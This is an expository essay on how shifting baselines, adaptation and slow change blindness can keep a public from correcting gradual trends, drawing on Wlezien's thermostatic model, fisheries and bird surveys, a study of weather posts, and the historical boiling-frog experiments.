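# Shifting baselines and adaptation: when gradual change escapes public correction

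## How a public corrects policy, and four ways the correction can fail

Shifting baselines and adaptation both lead people to treat changed conditions as normal. Ecologists use "shifting baselines" for the gradual lowering of what counts as a healthy sea or forest. Psychologists and economists use "adaptation" for the way feelings and expectations adjust to present circumstances. Both matter in politics because democratic government relies on complaint. When a policy or social trend goes further than people want, some of them object, and politicians who want to keep their seats pull back. If people don't notice how far things have gone, or stop minding, nobody objects and the trend continues. The worry is greatest for slow trends, such as rising income inequality, the commercial collection of personal data and, more recently, the handing of work and decisions to AI systems.

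Whether slow change really escapes public correction is an empirical question. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, gave political science its standard account of successful correction, the thermostatic model.

### The public as a thermostat

In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien describe the public as a thermostat and policymakers as the furnace. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the one its owner has chosen, and calls for heat while the room is too cold. If the analogy is sound, the public should call for change when policy differs from what people want, policymakers should act on the call, and the call should weaken as the gap closes. For example, a public that wants more defence spending asks for it, then asks less as spending rises. If the government overshoots, the public starts asking for cuts.

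Wlezien wrote this as a subtraction:

R = P* − P

P is the actual level of policy, and P* is the preferred level, meaning how much of it the public wants. R is the relative preference: the demand for more (when R is positive) or for less (when it is negative). Wlezien does not suppose that voters carry a budget figure in their heads, which "would border on the absurd". Some people simply want more than others, and the person in the middle of that range stands for the public. Written as changes from one year to the next, with Δ for "change in", the model becomes:

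ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

So demand for more can fall because policy has increased or because people have come to want less. Wlezien mentions this second, important possibility only in passing, noting that the favoured temperature "itself can change".

Suppose policy is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and both policy and the public's preferred level, P*, start at 40, so R is 0. Policy then rises to 60. If P* stays at 40, R falls to −20, and a politician can win support by promising cuts. If P* drifts up to 55 in the meantime, R is only −5, so three quarters of the pressure against the policy is gone even though policy has moved just as far. Anyone who sees only R cannot tell this case from one in which P* stayed at 40 and policy rose only to 45.

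### What surveys can and cannot measure

That limitation matters in practice because surveys record little besides R. Since 1973 the American General Social Survey has asked whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on areas such as defence, health and welfare. To answer, people have to compare the present level, or what they think it is, with the level they would like, so their answers give the sign of R. Wlezien turned the answers into a yearly series called net support by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". Net support is a rough measure, because between a quarter and a half of respondents say "about the right amount" and the question does not measure how strongly anyone feels.

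Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, point out that pollsters almost never ask about P* directly. A survey can do so, at least roughly. In one on the police budget in Austin, Texas, reported in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023), researchers asked residents how their ideal size for the force had changed over the past year or two. People who wanted more police funding tended to say that their ideal had grown, and people who wanted less tended to say that it had shrunk. Some of the demand may therefore have come from changes in P*, though people's memories of their own earlier opinions are unreliable.

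Elsewhere, researchers have to infer P* from something that plausibly drives it. They also have no common scale for the three quantities, so the model predicts only the direction of change. Other things equal, R should fall when P rises.

### Does demand fall when policy rises?

Americans' support for more defence spending has tended to fall as spending rises. Wlezien studied the years 1977 to 1991, using Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for how much defence they wanted. With that dislike held constant, each additional 1% in real appropriations (the sums Congress votes) lowered net support for more spending by 2.7 points. Unadjusted poll figures also show a shift. In January 1981, according to Gallup's *Military and National Defense*, 51% of Americans thought defence spending was too low and 15% thought it was too high. By November 1982, with Ronald Reagan's military build-up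 under way, 16% thought it was too low and 41% thought it was too high.

Fifteen yearly observations are weak evidence for a general theory, but the pattern also appears in other data. Soroka and Wlezien found it, with varying strength, in data covering 19 policy areas in the United States, Britain and Canada. Van Hauwaert and colleagues, using American data up to 2019, found that demand for social spending falls as total social spending rises.

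Wlezien's defence equation also has a constant term of 11.53. If appropriations and feelings about the Soviet Union had not changed, net support for more spending would have risen by about 11.5 points a year, which Wlezien reads as a steady rise in P*. Dividing 11.53 by 2.70 gives 4.3%, the yearly real growth in the defence budget that would have kept demand constant. A government could therefore have added 4% every year without meeting growing objection. To explain the rise in P*, Wlezien suggests that people may want more of most things as incomes grow, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues likewise find that preferred social spending rises with national income. The defence series cannot show whether people were also getting used to bigger budgets.

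### What the public has to know

Wlezien expected this correction only where policy is "clearly defined and salient", meaning that people can tell what the government is doing and care about it. The results support this. The response was far weaker for social programmes, at 0.18 points for each 1%. It was reliable when Wlezien added five programmes together, but welfare was the only one that drew a reliable response by itself. The public showed no response distinguishable from noise on crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

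In seven polls between 2001 and 2009, no more than 10% of Americans said that the country spent too little on foreign aid. Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026) reports that 31% said so in February 2026, after the Trump administration had cut the aid budget. Gallup thinks the cuts may explain the shift among Democrats, 58% of whom now say "too little". The comparison is loose because there are no readings from the seventeen years in between, but it fits the idea that people who ignore gradual changes in a budget may react to a cut that makes the news.

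Most people pay little attention to policy, and Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that they mostly don't keep track of it. In their account, voters know which party holds the White House and which party likes to spend, and they guess from that what policy is. Opinion then moves against the party in power, whatever that party has actually done. Van Hauwaert and colleagues tested this idea and found some support for it, but adding the president's party to their equation only slightly reduced the effect of spending itself.

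Recent opinion on immigration shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. When Gallup (2026) asked whether immigration should be "kept at its present level, increased or decreased", 29% chose a decrease, down from a peak of 55% in 2024. Almost all of the fall came within a year of the peak. Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025) attributes it to fewer illegal border crossings and the new administration's visible enforcement, which would make it a thermostatic response. But a Republican had also replaced a Democrat as president, and support for a decrease fell most among Republicans, by 40 points. Over the same year, the share of Americans calling immigration a good thing for the country rose from 64% to 79%, so P* may have moved as well.

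If voters rely heavily on party labels to judge policy, they are less likely to correct a trend that neither party is associated with, because a change of president gives them no information about it. News coverage is the other main channel, and the evidence on it is more reassuring. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien said that he and Soroka had expected people to react to the latest reported change in spending, but found what looked more like a response to signals accumulated over years. A public that adds up small changes would not miss their total, at least where journalists report each one. In education and the environment, though, the same research found no clear chain from policy through coverage to opinion.

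### Four separate failures

The equation leaves out the point of comparison that people need to feel a change. This baseline, B, is the level a person treats as normal and compares the present with. It differs from P*, since a commuter may regard a twenty-minute delay as normal and still want none. Adaptation is the movement of a baseline, a feeling or a preference toward the current level. Because the word covers changes in both B and P*, it helps to ask each time which has moved.

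The policy that rose from 40 to 60 may go uncorrected, first, because of misperception. People believe the level is still about 40, so as far as they know, they have what they want. This may explain some of Wlezien's null results, such as the one on space exploration. In principle, the remedy is to publish the current figure where people will see it.

With a shifted baseline, people know that the level is 60 and would still choose 40 if they were starting from scratch, so R is −20. But B has risen too, to 57, say, so the present looks ordinary and nothing prompts anyone to object. This explanation goes beyond Wlezien's model by assuming that people complain when they notice a departure from normal, and that the departure has to reach a certain size first. The detection threshold, θ, is the smallest gap between P and B that produces a complaint.

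How fast B follows P depends on the adaptation time, τ, which is the time a baseline needs to close about 63% of its distance to a new, steady level. If τ is five years and policy jumps from 40 to 60 overnight, B will be near 53 five years later, and people will have had some time to be annoyed. If policy climbs slowly enough, they might never become annoyed. The critical rate is the speed of change below which the gap never reaches θ. A reminder of the old level, such as a long statistical series or an old photograph, should help counter a shifted baseline.

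A reminder doesn't help once the preference itself has shifted. Here P* has moved to 55, and people don't mind when they hear that the level used to be 40. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. Atkinson and colleagues describe long, one-way changes in American attitudes to racial equality, women's equality and gay rights. Many people changed their minds, younger generations replaced older ones, and policy followed. Few would call that a breakdown of democratic control. It is more troubling when P* moves *because* P has moved, since the public then ends up endorsing whatever it gets. Any safeguard would have to come before the change, such as asking people what limit they would set and holding on to the answer.

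The last way correction can fail is inaction. People see 60, want 40, tell a pollster so, and do nothing more. Drawing on experience of running a polling firm, Deiseroth (2026) argues in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* that this is roughly the case with climate change in the United States, where most voters express concern but give the issue little weight when they vote. *Did the 2026 heatwaves move public opinion?* (Akehurst, 2026) summarises an older explanation from a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs. A problem suddenly gets attention, people demand action, the costs of acting become clear, and interest fades. Akehurst adds that the agencies and laws created when interest was at its peak remain, so fading demand need not undo a correction already made. More information will do little to overcome inaction, and people need a way to act that seems worth the effort.

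Governments can also hear a clear demand and ignore it. That is a fault in the furnace and lies outside the four.

The usual "too much or too little" question cannot sort these cases out. Net support can stay almost flat while policy climbs because people have not seen the climb, have come to regard it as normal, or have come to like it. Only a fuller set of questions would tell them apart. For the invented policy, now at 60, the answers would look roughly like this:

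| | Level people believe is in place | Level they treat as normal (B) | Level they want (P*) | Do they say "too much"? | Do they press for cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction works | 60 | 40 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Misperception | 40 | 40 | 40 | No | No |
| Shifted baseline | 60 | 57 | 40 | Seldom, unless reminded of the old level | Seldom |
| Shifted preference | 60 | 57 | 55 | A few do | Hardly |
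| Inaction | 60 | 40 | 40 | Yes | No |

A remedy aimed at the wrong failure will not work. Better statistics will not move people to act if they already know the figures and have come to like the conditions described, and a persuasion campaign will not help when people already agree but see nothing they can do.

None of the four failures requires slow change. A secret programme escapes notice however fast it grows, and voters can resign themselves to something that happened last week. The claim about slowness therefore has to be that, of two changes of the same size, the slower one meets less resistance because its slowness causes at least one of these failures. It is easy to imagine how slowness could cause misperception and shifted baselines, since small steps are harder to see and give B time to keep up. It is less obvious that P* would follow a slow change more readily than a fast one,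 and still less obvious why speed would determine whether people act on a gap they already feel.

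## Shifting baselines in fisheries, nature and weather

The idea that people's sense of normal can sink along with a slow decline comes from fisheries science. In 1995 Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, which criticised each generation of researchers for treating the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the proper state of the sea and measuring later losses from there. Stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation started work, and the smaller stocks became the new standard. If stocks fall by a third during each of four successive careers, about four fifths of the fish are gone by the end, but no researcher has seen a loss of more than a third.

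The observation predates the term. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) cite H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official. In 1903 he discussed how fishers had answered when asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Their answers changed steadily with age, which Dannevig took as a plain sign of how matters were "drifting". Pauly's essay had far more influence, and other works had cited it 1,560 times by March 2023.

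Pauly's baseline is B in the thermostat model. The actual level, P, is the abundance of fish, which falls below what people want, whereas the invented policy rose above what they wanted. If B falls with P, the sea looks normal and nobody demands smaller catches.

### Generational and personal amnesia

Researchers now also apply the idea to forests, birds, rivers and the climate. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, suggest a feedback loop in which people who expect less tolerate more damage, which lowers what the next generation expects.

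In 2009 Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways a baseline could shift. In generational amnesia, each cohort starts from the state it grew up with because its elders don't pass on what they knew, even if they haven't forgotten it. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change lose track of it and come to believe that things were always much as they are now. Generational amnesia can go no faster than young people replace old ones, so most witnesses to a ten-year trend would still be alive and able to object. Personal amnesia has no such limit, and it also makes witnesses unreliable as a check on the baseline.

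Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for showing that either has happened. The environment must have changed, and people's perceptions must differ by age or experience in a way that fits the change. Dannevig had inferred the state of the fish from people's opinions. A researcher needs evidence about the fish that is independent of those opinions, because old people may remember a golden age that never existed. Psychologists call this a memory illusion, and in a survey it looks the same as accurate memory. The second condition rules out cases where everybody is equally ignorant, because then people misperceive the environment but their baseline hasn't shifted.

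### What fishers, villagers and reserve managers remember

One of the best-known surveys comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where records suggest a steep fall in fish over about sixty years. For a 2005 paper, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many once-productive fishing sites. In a doctoral thesis reviewing the field, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Jones (2021) does not accept this as confirmation, because the survey used age as a proxy for experience. The objection is fair, but a fivefold difference is hard to explain by that alone. More seriously, nobody checked the older fishers' lists, species by species, against a separate count.

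Britain has long-running counts of garden birds, so people's memories of them can be checked. Papworth and colleagues found that older residents of a Yorkshire village knew more about how local bird numbers had changed over twenty years. Older, more experienced residents were also best at naming the three birds that used to be most common. Some villagers who thought nothing had changed named today's common birds as the common birds of the past, which is consistent with personal amnesia. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues asked 330 people about ten British species and compared the answers with national records. Older people's recollections matched the records more closely, and older people were more likely than younger people to think that three declining species needed conservation.

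Few results in this literature come as close to measuring political demand as that last one. It still falls well short of measuring political action, such as voting or writing to a minister, and older people may care more about birds for other reasons.

Age and experience of a place usually increase together, so most surveys cannot separate their effects. A recently built district of Harbin, in north-eastern China, allowed researchers to separate them because many residents of all ages had arrived recently. Local conditions had also worsened and then improved. Official figures put the number of fish species in the river at 79 in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, surveyed 1,018 people and scored their answers against the records. The length of time people had known the area predicted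 how much they knew about it, but their age did not. The survey estimated that people who had known the area for ten more years gave about a quarter more correct answers about what it had been like before development.

Most of Gao and colleagues' respondents in Harbin judged the direction of change correctly for green space, water quality and fish. But respondents tended to say that things had improved, even when they had lived through the decline, which Gao and colleagues count as personal amnesia. So the syndrome was present but not typical of the public. Respondents who got their environmental news from state-run television knew less about the area's earlier state, which suggests that some of the error came from what people had heard rather than from forgetting.

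### How much of the evidence meets the test

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures of what people perceived. In 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or reported more deterioration. The other 13 measures were unclear or contradictory, and including them lowers the share to 71%. Both shares are far higher than chance would produce if age made no difference.

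The count does not measure how large the differences are, because it gives a tiny, statistically insignificant gap the same weight as a huge one. Among studies that measured size, one in Italy found that the youngest fishers perceived over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while others found almost no difference by age. Researchers may also have left null results unpublished. Soga and Gaston think this is most likely in fisheries research, where many researchers set out specifically to find an age effect, and 22 of the 23 clear results on depleted natural resources, most of them about fishing, go the expected way. Climate studies are presumably less exposed to this bias, yet 24 of their 31 clear results also go the expected way, so publication bias may exaggerate the pattern but probably does not create it.

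The questions used in many of the studies pose a further difficulty. Some studies asked people directly what state of nature they regard as normal. Others asked how much things had changed, which Soga and Gaston acknowledge is a more indirect approach. A farmer of seventy may report more change than one of twenty-five simply from having watched for longer. Both could be right, and the younger farmer could still know well what the land was like before.

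Far fewer than 55 of the 64 studies pass the strict test. Soga and Gaston give no total for the studies that meet both conditions, but they report that most lacked detailed data on past conditions at the site, and they name only four examples that had such data. They argue that false memories are unlikely to explain much, because almost all the research took place where the environment really is deteriorating. Jones applies the test study by study and accepts only a few. One of the three cases in the 2009 paper by Papworth and colleagues passes, as does a survey of 300 adults in 13 Bolivian villages, where older people recognised more of the recorded loss of forest and wildlife. Several well-known papers fail because their evidence of past conditions came from the same kind of testimony that was being tested. Alleway and colleagues also judge that evidence is lacking on why baselines shift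 systematically and why the shift goes unnoticed.

All 73 studies compared age groups at a single time rather than following the same people over time. A lower baseline among the young might therefore reflect a lasting difference between generations, not a decline in what the whole population regards as normal. About four fifths of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers, whose work involves observing nature. The general public, most of whom have other jobs, might lose track of past conditions sooner, or might never have had much of a baseline.

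Professionals, the original target of Pauly's essay, may be less prone to the syndrome than it supposed. Jones asked people with different amounts of experience at British nature reserves how many pairs of six bird species there were now, how many there had been at their peak, and how many there ought to be. Experience made no significant difference to the answers, and Jones calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. People who work where somebody counts the birds every year can look up the old numbers.

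Such records can revive demand for restoration long after anyone alive remembers what was lost. Oyster reefs across southern Australia had disappeared so thoroughly that people no longer knew there had been any. Alleway and colleagues report that after historical research documented the loss, public and private funders backed restoration, with more than 40 projects due across five states by 2023. People's baseline seems to have shifted while their preference stayed intact, since many wanted the reefs back once they heard about them. But this may be a favourable case, because restoring a reef requires little of most people, and Soga and Gaston warn that the effect of environmental information is often limited and short-lived.

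Preferences can also change. Jones describes a community in rural Scotland that passionately opposed turning moorland back into woodland. One generation later, the community stopped the same trees from being felled. Reminding people of the open moor would presumably not have changed their minds, because by then they liked the wood.

### When unusual weather stops being worth mentioning

Some baselines move within a few years, much faster than generations replace each other. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured this by tracking when Americans mention the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of weather words to identify posts about weather and checked the results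 by hand on a sample of 6,000.

They then measured how unusual temperatures were against the average for each county and week of the year in 1981–1990, the earliest decade in their weather records. Since then, some places had warmed more than others, and the same place had often warmed in one season and not in another. Suppose the third week of March is 3°C colder than it was in the 1980s in two counties, but cold Marches have recently been common in only one of them. People in both counties should remark on the cold equally often if they still judge by the 1980s, but those used to cold Marches should remark on it less if they judge by recent years. The statistical model accounted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, the usual seasonal pattern in each state and any permanent differences between counties.

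In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the reference temperature prompted extra posts about the weather, but fewer where similar cold had occurred two to eight years earlier. After more than five consecutive years of such cold, there were no extra posts. Weather from two to four years earlier had the largest effect. Moore and colleagues conclude that people compare today's temperature with a moving average of those recent years, which no longer includes the 1980s.

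Comments on unusual heat faded even faster, but the evidence for this is weaker. Moore and colleagues found the pattern in hot weeks with relative humidity above 80%. When they included drier places, the initial reaction to heat was smaller and the estimates became too imprecise to show much about how it fades. This limitation matters because the study's main application is global warming. They based their model of the baseline on the cold results, which were more precise. Those results also implied slower adjustment, so using them does not exaggerate how fast people get used to warmth.

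People might stop mentioning a kind of weather because they have adapted, by buying air conditioners or changing their routines, so that it no longer bothers them. They might also stop because they have come to expect it, even though they suffer as much as before. The number of posts about the weather falls in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't show whether people are suffering less.

To tell them apart, Moore and colleagues took posts that did not mention the weather and used two standard word-scoring tools to rate how positive or negative they were. Extreme cold and humid heat both made these posts more negative. The effect persisted after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures.

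Complaints that depend on surprise will therefore stop while their cause is still doing harm. In the thermostat model, B had caught up with P, and nothing suggests that people had come to want the new conditions. Mood is only one measure of harm. Moore and colleagues chose it because they could measure it for the same places and weeks as the comments, and people may have adapted in ways that a word-scoring tool cannot detect, such as avoiding heatstroke.

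### A century of warming, measured against a moving baseline

Moore and colleagues then examined how remarkable future warming would seem to people who kept adjusting in this way. They used 40 runs of a climate model, each with different natural ups and downs, under RCP 8.5, a scenario of high, unmitigated greenhouse gas emissions. The United States warms greatly by 2100 compared with the 1981–2010 average, but the typical year is only slightly warmer than people would expect from the weather of two to eight years earlier, and 26% of years are cooler than they would expect. Because their baseline trails by only a few years, people have only a few years' warming to notice at any one time, and ordinary year-to-year variation is enough to hide it. Slower warming, under a lower-emissions scenario, would be harder still to notice.

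The projection assumes that a habit estimated from less than three years of Twitter posts will last until the end of the century. It also has Americans facing temperatures hotter than any in the data, where the body's limits might make heat impossible to ignore. It covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues say that storms, floods, droughts and wildfires may be much harder to get used to. The five-year figure is a candidate for the adaptation time τ for everyday weather, but not necessarily for anything else.

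The posts cannot show whether people want less done about climate change. Someone who no longer remarks on a warm October may still support a carbon tax because of what scientists report, or because their party favours one. In a first attempt to examine this link, Moore and colleagues compared counties and found that belief in climate change was related to how warm recent weather had been relative to the moving baseline, even after allowing for total warming since the 1980s. This hints that surprise strengthens belief, but people who believe in climate change do not necessarily demand a policy, and the researchers call for further work on the connection. It is also unclear how much news coverage influenced what people posted about. News organisations wrote less than 5% of the posts in a sample the researchers inspected, but coverage could still have prompted many of the others.

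They conclude only that rising temperatures may not be enough to produce widespread support for cutting emissions. Support could still come from other sources. If Deiseroth is right that concern about the climate seldom decides American votes, the main obstacle in the United States is inaction, and a shifted baseline can be only part of the explanation.

### Showing the same trend as a lake that stops freezing

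Presenting gradual warming differently may make it easier to notice. The lake in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze hard enough for skating and hockey, and residents felt the loss when it no longer did. A research group there wondered whether a yes-or-no fact like this makes a stronger impression than a temperature record. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some saw a graph of winter temperatures in a fictional town, and others saw a graph of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data to have equally strong trends over time.

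People who saw the lake rated the impact of climate change on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher than the temperature group did (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the group's own account of the work, those who saw only the lake graph also perceived a larger change in temperature than those who saw the temperatures. The result held up with records from real lakes.

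Liu and colleagues think the lake graph works by creating the illusion of a sudden shift. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a point at which the pattern had changed, and they agreed more closely on when it was, even though the underlying trend was gradual. Frozen winters slowly become rarer on the graph, but viewers see a break between the mostly frozen years and the mostly ice-free ones. Emotional attachment to skating, or the graph being easier to read, could also play a part.

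This complicates the idea that a reminder of the old level will undo a shifted baseline. Both groups could see the whole history, so they did not have to remember anything or watch a change as it happened, as people do in laboratory tests of slow change. The ordinary temperature record still made the weaker impression, so publishing a long series may not be enough if it is a gently sloping line. The lake graph is more persuasive partly because people see something in it that is not there. A government statistician might hesitate to exploit that, although every data point is accurate. The researchers did not test whether people who saw the lake graph would act on it.

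## Slow changes that observers miss, and the boiling frog story

People living through a slow trend don't usually have a graph of it, so they have to notice the change as it happens or remember how things used to be. Psychologists have tested both abilities, although over seconds instead of years. They found that people can miss a large, visible change because it happens gradually, an effect now called slow change blindness.

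### Looking straight at a change and missing it

By the late 1990s, psychologists knew that people often miss large changes that happen during an interruption. In one experiment, researchers secretly replaced the stranger a person was talking to, and many people did not notice. Most researchers thought the interruption was essential. A sudden change normally causes a flicker that draws attention to the right spot, and a blink or a blank screen hides that flicker. Without an interruption, people should notice the change if nothing else in view is moving.

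Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested that assumption in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*. They made pairs of photographs that differed in one respect, such as a house with and without its chimney, and dissolved one into the other over 12 seconds. Viewers knew what kind of change to look for, watched the whole time, and then clicked where they thought it had happened. A second group saw the original for 11 seconds, a blank grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered version. A third group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what the researchers might alter.

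| Share of changes located | Instant swap | 12-second dissolve | Blank screen between pictures | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added or removed | 97% | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| Object changed colour | 92% | 31% | 41% | 20% |

Nine people viewed the changes as instant swaps, and their results confirm that the changes were big enough to see. When the same changes happened gradually, viewers missed about a third of the added or removed objects and more than two thirds of the new colours. For objects, the difference between the dissolve and the blank screen could easily be chance. For colours, viewers did worse with the dissolve than with the blank screen, even though the change was in full view throughout. That difference is only just statistically significant, with twelve people in each group.

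Objects may have been easier to spot because a half-faded chimney looks transparent, which is odd in a photograph, while a car halfway between red and brown looks normal. Simons and colleagues ran the colour experiment partly to remove this clue. The size of the altered area made no reliable difference in either experiment, though it ranged in the first from less than 1% of the picture to nearly 10%.

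Simons and colleagues conclude that a gradual change can be visible without drawing attention. Viewers who happened to be looking at the chimney could see it fade, but nothing made them look there. They also suggest, more speculatively, that people expect any visible change to catch their eye and so don't try to memorise the picture. People who expect a blank screen know they will have to remember what came before it. One woman in a pilot study seems to have realised this. Partway through, she began studying each picture at the start, shutting her eyes until the film ended, and comparing the result with what she remembered.

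### What people remember of the earlier picture

Her method depends on remembering the first picture well enough. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, examined what people remember when they miss a slow change. They showed viewers a 20-second video in which a large central area changed colour over 16 seconds. Then they covered the area and showed a comparison picture, with the area in a colour from some stage of the video. Viewers had to say whether this picture matched what they had seen just before the cover appeared.

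The cover was sometimes a plain grey patch, which leaves very brief visual memories intact, and sometimes a busy cartoon, which disrupts them. By comparing the answers, Frey and colleagues could separate a precise but fragile memory, which held only the most recent colours, from a longer-lasting one that was too coarse to distinguish one stage of the change from another. So people who missed the change remembered something of what they had seen, but comparing their memories would probably not have revealed the change.

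In an earlier experiment described by Frey and colleagues, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) slowly rotated the viewpoint of a scene. Viewers missed the rotation but noticed when the scene returned to its starting view. Their memory of the scene had apparently been updating as the view turned, so by the end the original view looked wrong. Laloyaux and colleagues (2008) found evidence that the updated memory mixes recent stages with earlier ones. Americans seem to judge their weather against a similar moving average.

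In the thermostat model, B had followed P without the viewers knowing it. Something similar may happen in politics, as the foreign aid polls suggested. A subsidy that grew a little every year for twenty years might attract no comment until someone abolished it. But sudden reversals also take something away from identifiable people, which would explain the anger even if visual memory played no part.

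### From seconds of vision to years of politics

Political trends are far slower than the changes in these experiments. Simons and colleagues distinguish their dissolves from changes like the growth of grass, which are too slow for anyone to see happening. Inequality also rises too slowly for even an attentive citizen to see, so the finding that visible movement fails to draw attention does not apply directly. The results on memory are more relevant, because a person can detect such a trend only by comparing the present with something earlier.

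Even there, the analogy is loose. A viewer has no reason to remember the exact shade of a wall in a photograph, but tenants have good reason to remember their rent, because it is written in their contract and people often complain about it. People probably remember some political facts far better than they remember colours, and they never knew others, such as how many companies held their data ten years ago. Viewers in the experiments also knew that something was changing and had nothing to do but look for it, which is rarely true of citizens.

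The biggest difference is that every viewer worked alone, whereas a public can correct a trend if a few people notice it and tell the rest. For colour changes, the hardest case, a viewer's 31% success rate implies about a 14% chance of really seeing a given change, after allowing for lucky guesses. If twelve viewers each had that chance independently, there would be an 83% probability that at least one of them saw it.

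This arithmetic is too optimistic if some changes are hard for everybody to notice, as the experiments suggest. Viewers tended to miss the changes in the same pictures in both the gradual and the blank-screen conditions. A witness also has to be believed, and the only person in the room who says the wall used to be green may be outvoted. But a country does not have to rely on chance witnesses. Statistical offices keep records of earlier conditions, and opposition parties and campaign groups have reasons to show them to people. Slow change blindness is therefore a plausible cause of misperception where nobody keeps or publicises records. Where records exist, the more likely problem is that people see them and are unimpressed, as with the temperature graph.

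### How slowly a frog has to be heated

According to a familiar story, a frog dropped into hot water will jump out, but a frog in cold water that warms slowly will stay until it dies. Some writers repeat this as fact and others dismiss it as a myth. The experiments behind the two views seem to conflict mainly because the researchers heated the frogs at very different speeds.

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz gradually heated frogs in water in 1869 while looking for the seat of the soul. He raised the temperature from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes. Frogs without brains stayed put, but intact frogs tried to escape once the water reached 25 °C.

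Three years later Heinzmann, a medical student at Jena, heated frogs much more slowly. *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven* ("On the effect of very gradual changes in thermal stimuli on the sensory nerves") starts from the everyday observation that a finger in gradually warming water can bear a temperature that would feel unpleasant if the finger went straight in. Heinzmann asked how far this tolerance could go, and whether an animal might die of heat without trying to get away.

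Heinzmann's first frogs had damaged brains and hung from a hook with one leg in the water. In one trial, the water warmed to 38.6 °C over 80 minutes. The heat made the leg rigid, but the frog did not move. When Heinzmann then dipped in the other leg, it reacted vigorously. So the frog's reflexes still worked, and that temperature would normally trigger them.

Intact frogs were harder to test. The first ones grabbed at the hook, so Heinzmann hung the next from under its forelegs and eventually stopped hanging them. In the best trial, a frog sat on moss in a glass basin, free to jump out, behind a cardboard screen with peepholes. The water warmed from 23 °C to 39 °C in 95 minutes. The frog never moved, and at the end it was completely rigid. In a repeat, a frog stirred at 38.5 °C but moved only the front of its body, which had not been fully under water, and the submerged part was already stiff.

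Heinzmann also found a limit. Every trial that warmed the water faster than roughly 0.3 °C a minute failed.

In the 1880s, the American biologist William Sedgwick reviewed the conflicting results and proposed a way to reconcile them. Even a normal frog will stay still if the water heats slowly enough, but a rate that most people would call gradual can be too fast. Modern debunkings usually rely on the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who described tests in which the water warms by about 2 °F (1.1 °C) a minute. The frogs grow more active as the water warms, and they jump out if the container lets them. This rate is nearly four times Heinzmann's limit, so Heinzmann would also have expected the frogs to try to escape.

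| Experiment | Warming per minute | Time to warm by 16 °C | What intact frogs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goltz | 3.8 °C | 4 minutes | Tried to escape |
| Tests described by Hutchison | 1.1 °C | 14 minutes | Grew restless and jumped out if they could |
| Heinzmann's limit | About 0.3 °C | 53 minutes | Moved in every faster trial |
| Heinzmann's best trial | 0.17 °C | 95 minutes | Sat still until rigid |

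Much of the scepticism concerns a later retelling. In *The New Psychology* (1897), Edward Scripture wrote that a live frog could be boiled without moving, and cited a German experiment in which the water warmed by 0.002 °C a second and the frog was dead after two and a half hours. Critics have objected that the water would warm by only 18 °C in that time, so to end at boiling point it must have started at 82 °C, which would have killed the frog immediately. But the frog could have died without the water boiling. A rise of 18 °C would take the water from 21 °C to 39 °C, about the temperature at which Heinzmann's frogs went rigid. The rate is easy to miscopy, though, and with an extra zero, at 0.0002 °C a second, the water would warm by less than 2 °C in the same time and leave the frog unharmed.

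The story is probably true of some frogs at some rates of warming, but the evidence is old and has a serious weakness. Heinzmann reports that a great many trials with intact frogs failed, and blames disturbances such as a slammed door or a falling object. That may be right, but an experimenter who expects the frog to sit still can always find a noise to explain why it moved. Heinzmann also described only some of the trials. The rate of warming also does not explain every result, because a brain-damaged frog in Heinzmann's experiments tried to escape at about 0.4 °C a minute, while Goltz's brainless frogs stayed put in water that warmed nearly ten times as fast.

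If the results are sound, frogs have something like the critical rate defined earlier, near 0.3 °C a minute. However, the mechanism may differ from the one that people who tell the story have in mind. Heinzmann thought that above a certain temperature the frogs fell into a sleep-like state, after which they could be heated a little faster. If so, the frogs were stupefied by the heat rather than used to it. The political counterpart would be a trend that removes people's ability to object, which is a different danger from a trend they fail to notice.

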